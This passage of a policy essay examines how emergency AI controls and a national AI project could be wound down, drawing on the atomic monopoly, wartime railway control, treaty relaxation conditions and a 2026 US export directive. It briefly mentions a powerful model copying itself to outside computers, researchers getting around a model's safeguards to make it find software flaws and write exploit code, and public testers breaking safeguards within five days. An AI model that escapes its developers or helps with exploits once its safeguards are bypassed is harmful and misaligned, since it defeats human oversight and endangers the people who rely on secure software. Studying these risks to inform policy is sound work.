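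Fagan sets out the conditions under which such effects occur, but not how large they usually are. The effects could be welcome after an AI regime expires, if companies kept testing models for dangerous abilities without a legal duty to. But companies might also keep sending officials information about their customers because both sides had got used to it.

### The atomic monopoly

A government can also keep a power because it owns what the power produced. The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, was a wartime operation under the US Army. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the government still had laboratories, enormous plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and the knowledge to build more bombs, all of which somebody had to own and guard.

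The War Department supported a bill that would have left military officers with a large role. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. On 1 January 1947, the Commission took over the project and its roughly 40,000 workers, most of whom worked for contractors.

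This put civilians in charge of the monopoly but made it permanent, because the Act had no end date. It gave the government sole ownership of fissionable material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could run these plants as contractors but could not own a power reactor.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own and operate reactors under licence. The government continued to own the fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership, and it kept its monopoly on enriching uranium until it sold that business in 1998. The civilian monopoly took half a century to dismantle, and the government never gave up control of nuclear weapons.

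In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly and proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic plants. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A national AI project that promised to hand its models to an international body would face the same dispute over who had to act first.

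A monopoly on AI could be shorter than the one on atomic energy. No private nuclear industry existed in 1946, so few companies were demanding their plants back. A national AI project would displace large companies with customers, lawyers and shareholders, and these companies would press for its end from the start. But an AI model might also be easier to keep secretly than a plutonium plant.

### What a national AI project would leave behind

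The table shows the main difficulty with each way of disposing of a national AI project's assets, including any lead it had over everyone else.

| Asset | Destroy it | Publish it | Divide it | Hand it over whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Nobody can prove that no copy remains | Anyone can use them, and nobody can recall them | More holders means more chances of theft | The new holder gains the same power |
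| Data centres | Expensive equipment goes to waste | Only their location and capacity can become public | Many buyers may start racing | One buyer may dominate the industry |
| Staff and their knowledge | People can't unlearn what they know | Research secrets help reckless developers too | Some may work for hostile states | One employer could rebuild the project |
| Data | Copies may survive | Personal and military secrets leak | Each holder needs its own safeguards | The new holder can train a similar model |
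| Lead over others | It fades only as others catch up | Rivals abroad gain as much as companies at home | The recipients may form a cartel | The new holder starts far ahead |

A trained model is a long list of numbers. A model with 2 trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in 27 minutes. Inspectors could watch technicians erase every known copy and still easily miss one. With 20 copies and a 98 percent chance of finding each, inspectors would miss at least one about a third of the time.

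South Africa's nuclear weapons were easier to account for. It had built six bombs and taken them apart by 1991. After the government admitted this in 1993, international inspectors compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained. A missing bomb would have left a gap in the accounts. Copying a model uses up no material, so the only comparable evidence is a log of every copy. The project would have to keep that log from its first day, in a form that its own staff could not alter. Even a complete log of what the staff had done might not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself to outside computers, even before its training was complete.

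Publishing the model would end the monopoly at once, but anyone could then remove its safeguards. Giving it to five companies would allow some competition while keeping some control. If each company had a 5 percent chance of having the model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 percent. Destroying the model would lower the risk of theft, but hospitals or the armed forces might depend on it by then, and a rival state might have an equally powerful one. The legislature could have the project delete its most dangerous models and license several companies to run the less capable ones. The independent reviewer's staff would have to test the models to decide which belonged in each group.

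**Data centres.** Computing hardware is the easiest asset to check. Large data centres are visible from the air and use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count the chips and record their serial numbers. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national project develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls built into chips. The same tools could help outsiders confirm that the project had stopped using its own chips.

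Hardware also matters, because the chips that train a model can then run many copies of it. Suppose a data centre trained a model using 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the model needs 2 trillion operations to produce each word or piece of a word, the same centre could produce about 58 million of them a second. That would be enough for more than a million copies each writing 50 a second, if running the model uses the chips as efficiently as training it. The number would probably be lower in practice, but a project that kept both its model and its data centres could still run more copies than most companies have employees.

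The government could return seized centres to their former owners, as the United States did with its railways after the First World War. It could sell the rest in lots and limit how many each buyer could own. It could also release a few centres at each stage of the wind-down, so that the buyers did not all start racing at once.

**Staff.** The researchers would know which methods had worked and, just as usefully, which had failed. A company that hired most of them could rebuild much of the project. A law could limit how many any one company may hire for the first two years, though this would restrict people who had done nothing wrong. Unemployed experts could also be dangerous. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills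 to other states. A similar scheme for AI researchers would cost far more per person because their salaries are much higher.

**Data.** The project's data could include medical and tax records, military files and everything people had typed into its models. Officials should be able to return or delete most of this, and privacy regulators could audit their work, but an audit could not rule out hidden copies. The models' saved answers are a less obvious problem, because a developer can use them to train a new model to imitate the old one. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model, and they gained much of R1's reasoning ability. A large archive of a deleted model's best work could therefore help someone build a substitute.

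The project's lead over other developers would consist mostly of knowledge, and a government can do little about that except share the knowledge or wait for others to catch up. Publishing the research would help domestic companies, but also foreign rivals and careless developers. The project could instead share its methods privately with several licensed companies, which could check whether those methods reproduced the project's results. If they didn't, the project would probably be holding something back. Private sharing would also give the licensed companies an advantage over everyone else and a reason to keep it.

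### Why ending the legal authority is not enough

How much power a lapse removes depends on the form of the regime. A licensing authority's power is mostly its legal right to refuse a licence. Once that right lapsed, the authority would still have companies' trade secrets, the results of dangerous tests and a register of who owned which chips. These are worth protecting or deleting, but they wouldn't let the authority stop anyone from training a model. An international limit that lapsed would also leave behind inspectors' records and equipment, and perhaps some confiscated chips.

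A national project is different because most of its power comes from what it owns. Suppose its legal monopoly lapses when its methods are two years ahead of its nearest competitor's and it has ten times as much computing. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of better algorithms are worth about nine times as much computing, so the competitor would need about 90 times its present computing to match the project. After the lapse, competitors would be free to build advanced AI, but the project would keep both advantages and could still outpace them, win their customers and hire their staff.

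Cutting off public funding would not be enough if the project was by then earning more from its models than it received from the legislature. The law would also have to stop the project from selling services or signing new contracts after its authority lapsed.

Hastings-Woodhouse advises the leaders of a national project to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. The law that creates the project should also specify what will happen to each asset if nobody votes to renew it. Legislators can agree on this more easily at the start, before anyone knows which companies or agencies would gain from the assets. If they leave the plan until the end, the project's own staff will probably write it, because nobody else will know what assets the project has.

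The assets would still need protection during the disposal. If all legal authority ended at once, nobody would have the right to guard the models or the duty to erase them. When a company goes bankrupt, a court can appoint a liquidator, who takes control from the directors, sells what the company owns and pays its debts, but can't use its money to start a new business. An AI law could likewise provide for a caretaker from outside the project who could guard, test, transfer and delete models, but not train new ones or use existing ones for any other purpose.

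The project would have to give the caretaker its passwords, encryption keys and logs of copies several months before the end date. If the project refused, the legislature would find out while it still controlled the project's money and could ask a court to act. The caretaker would also need an end date, perhaps two years after the project's, and a rule that any assets left by then go to the recipients named in the original law. Otherwise the caretaker might become the new owner, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it took over the Army's plants.

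## Ending on a date or when the danger has passed

A legislature that has planned how to dispose of a national AI project must also decide when to start. It can set a date or provide that control ends once the danger has passed.

### How each kind of ending can fail

Anyone can check whether a date has arrived. But legislators choose the date before they know how long the danger will last, so the power may end too early or last years longer than needed. A condition such as "when advanced AI is safe" fits the purpose better, but somebody has to decide whether it has been met, and a person who wants control to continue can always ask for more evidence.

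Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of ending each year. A regime that always stops after five years will stop too early 59 percent of the time. If an expert panel instead reviews the danger every year, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring it over at each review while it persists, the regime will stop too early about 31 percent of the time. That is a clear improvement, though perhaps smaller than people would expect from a panel that seldom makes this mistake. A panel reluctant to declare the danger over would let the regime run too long. If it had only a 20 percent chance at each review of recognising that the danger had ended, it would take five reviews on average to do so.

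The ideal condition would be a public event that the regime's officials could not prevent, fake or hide. The US Congress came close to this in 1918 when it linked the end of federal control of the railways to a peace treaty.

### How the US government took the railways and gave them back

In November 1917, seven months after the United States entered the First World War, the country had 148,000 too few freight cars. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways at the end of December and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo's Railroad Administration ran competing lines as a single system. According to Financial History (2024), it pooled equipment, cut more than 10 percent of passenger train miles and replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 shared ones. A year later the country had a slight surplus of freight cars.

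Under the Federal Control Act, which Congress passed in March 1918, federal control of the railways could last for the war and a reasonable time afterwards, but no more than 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. The president could return the railways sooner. A Senate committee had wanted control to end one year after the war, according to the Dominion's *American Railways in War Time* (1918). Congress declared that the Act was emergency legislation and that it did not settle who should own or run the railways in future.

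The Federal Control Act also let the government guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. The government would keep any income above that amount and cover any shortfall. It had to return the property in substantially as good repair as when it took control.

The fighting stopped on 11 November 1918. A month later, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control of the railways for five years, to 1 January 1924, and said that Wilson agreed, according to the Atlanta Georgian's *Conference on Extension of Armistice Begins* (1918). He argued that an extension would take the railways out of politics, allow a large programme of improvements and give unified control a fair test. A 1919 article quoted in Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* explains why he objected to the 21-month limit. The government could no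 longer justify improvements as a wartime need, so it depended on the owners' cooperation. Even with their consent, he thought 21 months was too short to draw up and carry out a national plan.

Senator Frank Kellogg, a Republican, called the request a "deliberate effort" to bring in permanent government ownership. He thought its supporters knew that the public would reject government ownership and wanted to postpone the decision until opinion had changed.

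Congress did not grant the extension. In May 1919 Wilson announced that the owners would get their railways back at the end of the year. But Congress had still not agreed on a law to govern the return, and *Railroads Go Back March 1* (1919), a newspaper report, records that the White House did not think the companies were ready. On 24 December Wilson issued a proclamation, relying on his power to return the railways early, that moved the date to 1 March 1920.

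U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920) became law on 28 February, just in time to end federal control of the railways at one minute past midnight on 1 March. It removed the president's powers over the railways' operation, rates and finances, and provided another $200 million to settle claims. It also guaranteed the companies' income for six more months. The president kept an older power to seize railways in wartime. Roosevelt used it in 1943 and Truman in 1950, both during labour disputes, though the companies' managers kept running the trains.

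The limit linked to the peace treaty never took effect. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, the Senate had not ratified a treaty, so the 21 months had not begun. The United States later made a separate peace with Germany, which the president proclaimed in November 1921. Without the decisions of 1919 and 1920, federal control could legally have lasted until August 1923, less than five months before the date McAdoo had requested.

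Congress had chosen a condition that anyone could verify and that no railway official controlled. It still failed, because senators were arguing about the League of Nations, an issue unrelated to the railways. A fixed outer date, such as 1 January 1921, would have prevented this. The clause may still have helped indirectly, because McAdoo expected it to take effect and had to ask Congress openly for more time.

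### Why federal control of the railways ended

Federal control of the railroads lacked most of the five features. The government used the power every day to run trains, and it covered a whole industry. No independent reviewer had to report whether control was still necessary. The provision for default termination had no practical effect until a treaty came into force.

Government was divided for part of the time. Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1918 and took control the following March, while Wilson, a Democrat, remained president. But McAdoo had made his request to the outgoing Democratic Congress, which also did not grant it. Wilson then announced the return himself, so the new Congress did not have to force him. The two sides argued mainly about the terms, including strikes and how long to continue the guarantee.

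Several other things seem to have mattered more:

- **Owners were waiting.** The companies still owned their tracks and trains, and the government had kept their staffs almost intact. The 1919 newspaper report therefore expected the return to raise legal and financial problems more than practical ones.
- **The losses were public.** The government lost about $646 million in two years, more than a third of what it had guaranteed the owners over that time.
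- **The emergency visibly ended.** Shippers, managers and passengers had put up with restrictions during the fighting, but Financial History recounts that this patriotic spirit disappeared after the armistice.

Railway workers wanted to keep federal control. McAdoo had raised their wages, and their unions campaigned in 1919 for permanent public ownership. *Don't You Hear all the Railroad Men Squeak?* (2014) argues that McAdoo used the Railroad Administration to build a following for a presidential campaign. A power can therefore end even when a large workforce wants to keep it, at least if owners have a legal right to take their property back.

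The owners of AI companies taken over by the government could play the same part as the railway owners, but their companies would be harder to restore. A locomotive returned in good repair was still useful in 1920, whereas a two-year-old AI model might be worth very little. The railway formula, which based payments on average income over three years, would also underpay fast-growing companies. If a company had earned $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion in the three years before a takeover, the average would be $4.3 billion, less than half its latest income. A company that had lost money would get nothing. The Federal Control Act let the president agree on a different sum in exceptional cases, but most AI companies might be exceptional. If the guarantee were too generous, owners who earned a safe income without doing any research might be in no hurry to take their companies back.

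The larger difference is that an AI regime would have no event like the armistice of November 1918, when everyone knew the fighting had stopped. Researchers might disagree for years about whether advanced AI had become safe, and the regime's own officials might hold the best evidence.

### Conditions for loosening a limit on AI

Finke examines how an international limit on the computing power used to train AI should end. Finke defines a relaxation condition as one that, when met, raises the limit. The limit could rise several times before it stopped mattering, so it could be lifted gradually.

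Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The negotiators mostly wrote rules for members who wanted to leave early. Several of the arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

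The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, shows how a limit can end at the wrong moment. Any member could end the treaty with two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date, just as the danger of a naval race was growing.

Finke proposes four criteria for a relaxation condition, in descending order of importance:

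1. Accuracy: the condition comes true only when people have dealt adequately with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: members keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has come true.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's grades for seven options.

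| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
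| Leave the conditions for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

No option gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. The grades are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but concedes that a safe record under the limit may be weak evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

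Ranking verifiability third is risky when the members are rivals. Suppose the United States and China adopted a condition that tracked the danger well but was hard to verify. If one believed AI had become safe and the other didn't, the first might start training without the other's agreement.

Progress in preparedness, the option with the best grade for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Members could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit. But a government might care more about mass unemployment than extinction, or accept more risk than the council would. Members could instead give the council a list of narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that an AI system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

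Narrow tests can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If passing the first test had been the condition for raising the limit, the limit might have risen because of a safeguard that soon failed.

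### A five-year limit or an open-ended halt

Finke recommends that the limit end after five years. A new organisation, set up during that time, would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the members would have to agree to them. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed after five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed themselves to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke reverses that order by setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

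A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke based this notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and begun building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause at all.

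The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years. The conference would examine how the agreement was working but would not have to vote on keeping it. Any amendment would need the council's consensus. A technical body could adjust details such as the computing thresholds, but the council could veto its changes.

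| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years | Unlimited |
| If members cannot agree on the next step | The limit ends, unless they agree to extend it | The halt continues |
| Notice before withdrawal | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties of a member that leaves | None proposed | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

A country that withdrew under the second plan would still face sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the halt would apply even to countries that left the agreement. The right to withdraw therefore does little to make the regime temporary.

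Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting the halt. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of success, and experts would need to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious AI project under global monitoring might also be needed, and world leaders could add requirements on unemployment or concentrated power. The draft articles on revision and duration don't make any of these conditions binding, so either the United States or China could block an amendment to end the halt, even if most scientists thought it was safe.

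Finke's plan has the opposite weakness. If extending the limit requires every member to agree, a country that wants to race only has to reject each proposed condition and wait five years. Finke suggests that members could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. Companies that expected the limit to end could also spend the last year preparing huge training runs.

Both plans would also need to define agreement among scientists. The conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues quotes a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the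 chance below 10 percent. Someone could call that majority a consensus, although Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent risk far too high. A usable condition would have to specify who counts as an expert, how many must agree and how small the risk must be.

### Whether the danger will pass

These plans assume that the acute risk period can end. Three developments might end it.

**Safety research** could show people how to build advanced AI that reliably does what they intend. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that anyone could be confident it would be enough. Some AI companies hope to speed up the research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems that can solve it may already be dangerous.

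Even a complete solution would protect people only from developers who used it. Nearly every developer might adopt safe methods if they cost no more than unsafe ones, but a careless company or a hostile state would have a reason to skip them if they doubled the cost of training. Safe methods would also not stop someone from deliberately building a weapon.

Better defences could make such misuse less harmful. Companies could use AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploited them, and governments could improve disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some technologies may favour the attacker and even a successful defence may arrive too late. They give biological weapons as a possible example.

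An agreement among the leading countries to work together on one cautious project could remove the pressure to race, because no member would have to choose between safety and falling behind. This would reduce the original danger, but the project would itself be a central AI regime that would also need to end.

The main reason to think the danger won't pass is that better methods keep reducing the computation needed to train powerful AI. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and a good home graphics card can perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in about eleven and a half years someone could train an equally capable model on one card in a year. A single card might not have enough memory, and nobody knows whether the trend, which comes from a 2024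 estimate, will continue that long. But faster chips would bring the date forward, and so could a sudden advance like the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

As AI training gets cheaper, the danger might grow every year, and so would the powers needed to contain it. The usual argument for temporary powers assumes that the danger will recede, which Berman doubted would happen by the end date. Inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres, but to prevent dangerous training at home they would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid this, they propose banning some AI research. If the ban worked, it would slow the fall in training costs and give safety research more time. But it would have to last as long as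 the halt, and it might hold back some safety research that depends on the same methods.

The overall risk depends roughly on how many developers could build a dangerous system and how likely each of them is to cause a catastrophe. If the number of capable developers tripled each year while safety research halved the risk from each one, the overall risk would be about 7.6 times as large after five years. If research instead cut the risk from each developer to a quarter of its previous level every year, the overall risk would fall by about three quarters in five years. The acute risk period therefore ends only if safety improves faster than access spreads, and nobody has good estimates of either rate.

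Falling costs also help defenders, who could run better systems on far more computing than a lone attacker has. People who think the danger depends on how far attackers are ahead of defenders tend to expect it to pass, since a model that would be catastrophic today might be manageable in ten years, much as an old computer virus does little harm to an updated machine. But defenders' better AI might not help if a single model could help someone release a pandemic before anyone could respond. People who think this could happen have more reason to want permanent controls.

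A halt could prolong the danger, because law-abiding defenders would have to stay below the ceiling while secret developers kept finding cheaper methods. Scher and colleagues would still allow specialised AI for safe purposes, and some of it could strengthen defences. But if a halt is to last until the world is ready, it has to let people do the necessary preparation.

### Attaching conditions to a date

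An end date and an end condition work better together if the condition can end control early but can never extend it past the date. The railway law worked roughly this way, since Wilson could return the lines before the legal limit. But that limit was not a fixed calendar date, and an AI law would need one. The legislature would still vote before that date, and the conditions would give members something definite to debate. A government that wanted to continue the regime would have to explain which conditions remained unmet and why.

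Different dangers also need different conditions. A law could allow a tenfold rise in the training ceiling once safeguards against misuse had survived a year in which anyone could try to break them for a large reward, since a closed test can miss what outsiders find in five days. It could allow a further rise once 80 percent of randomly chosen researchers surveyed put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. These figures are only examples, but the legislature should fix the actual ones at the start, because officials could otherwise raise the standard whenever it was nearly met.

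For a national project, the fixed date matters more than the conditions, because the project would control most of the evidence about its own models. An international halt is harder, because ending it on a fixed date could restart the race, while continuing it until all members agreed to end it would let one country prolong it indefinitely. If the members could not agree, the ceiling could rise by one step, as in a staged wind-down, and they could try again a year later. A country that wanted to race would then gain a little by refusing to agree, and a country that wanted a permanent halt would lose a little each year.

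Neither an end date nor an end condition will help if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper and defences never catch up. In that case, people who want controls should argue openly for permanent ones, with narrow powers overseen by the ordinary courts. Congress did something similar in 1920, when it ended government operation of the railways but strengthened the permanent commission that regulated them.

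## AI controls of 2025 and 2026 measured against the five features

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models without setting an end date or publishing a condition for lifting the restriction. It withdrew the restriction 18 days later, although the order had almost none of the five features. Bills now before Congress would replace such orders with statutory powers, which would probably be harder to end.

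### The export-control directive of June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software weaknesses and write code that exploited one of them.

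On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

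Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence, because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need.

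Neither provision fitted the order well. The regulation concerns certain countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

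Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy of it. But export rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no reason for the restriction, and the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objected that this left the public uninformed about the threat.

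The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick credited two weeks of working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

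In return, Anthropic made several commitments, listed in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's final letter reserved the option to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

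### Why the directive ended so quickly

The directive would have continued if nobody had acted, so Anthropic needed a decision from the department that had restricted it. No independent reviewer had to report on whether the restriction was necessary. Anthropic says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the researchers worked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress had no vote, so the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, could only raise questions about what looked like a significant new use of export controls.

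The disruption the order caused probably did more to end it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had given officials a specific fix they could cite when they backed down.

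The order covered only two models from one company, so Lutnick could lift it without giving up any other control. But a power aimed at a single company is easy to abuse. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

The licence requirement ended, but the government continued to influence the release of new models. An executive order of 2 June expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Even so, on 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) dates the wider release to 9 July. By December, a law requiring approval before release would in effect have formalised what the administration was already doing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,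 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

An end date could not have stopped this informal control, because OpenAI's delay rested on a voluntary agreement and there was no legal power to expire. A law that put an end date on licensing would also need to stop officials from getting the same result through private requests backed by the threat of another export order.

Two earlier US controls also ended by executive decision. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety plans and test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, which ended the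 rule in practice.

All three controls ended soon after they began, when few people depended on them. They are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a licensing authority with several hundred staff and a ten-year record of decisions. Each ended because of a change of president or a private bargain, and legislators cannot schedule either.

### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

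- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or the inputs it uses to develop them.

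Hashim and colleagues mention no end date for any of these powers. A short comparison could easily omit one, since sunset clauses often appear near the end of a bill, but an end date on a new licensing system would be a prominent concession and so harder to overlook.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the fourth proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to take part before releasing systems above a computing threshold. The programme appears to end after seven years unless Congress renews it. If so, the bill has default termination, but one vote every seven years is a weak check. If each renewal vote had a 10 percent chance of failing, the programme would have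 a 73 percent chance of lasting more than 21 years.

Legislators had considered time limits. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit probably made the override easier for states and their allies to accept. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and four other members, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's later version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

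The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent organisations to check whether companies' AI models are safe. These organisations would not judge whether the government still needed its power, as the independent reviewers that mattered in Britain and India did. An organisation that depended on income from mandatory checks would also have a reason to want them to continue, so Congress would have to give the job of reviewing the power to somebody else.

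Without an end date, political disagreement would help keep these powers in force. If one of the bills had become law, the Democratic Congress that meets in January 2027 could not easily repeal it, because Trump could veto the repeal and would control the department that held the power.

The SAFE AI draft also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous AI, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would hold the draft's most drastic power without most of the standards and testing meant to guide it. If the emergency power is mainly meant to cover this gap, Congress could make it lapse on the day the ordinary rules take effect, unless it votes to keep both.

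### Two laws that already have end dates

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update some technical details without new legislation. One is the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Commission received these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

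The Commission must report on its use of the powers nine months before the end date, which gives legislators six months to read the report and object. That is better than the nine weeks they might get under the revived scanning permission, though here the Commission would be reporting on itself. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers at any time or block a particular update. But the Parliament needs an absolute majority to revoke them, and the motion to reject the scanning text failed in July 2026 because it lacked one.

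If these powers lapsed, companies would still have their duties under the AI Act, and the threshold would stay at 10²⁵ until legislators passed a new law. As algorithms improved, the frozen threshold would miss increasingly capable models just below it. This is a sensible reason for tacit renewal, since a sunset clause on the power to adjust a rule can leave the rule in force but make it worse.

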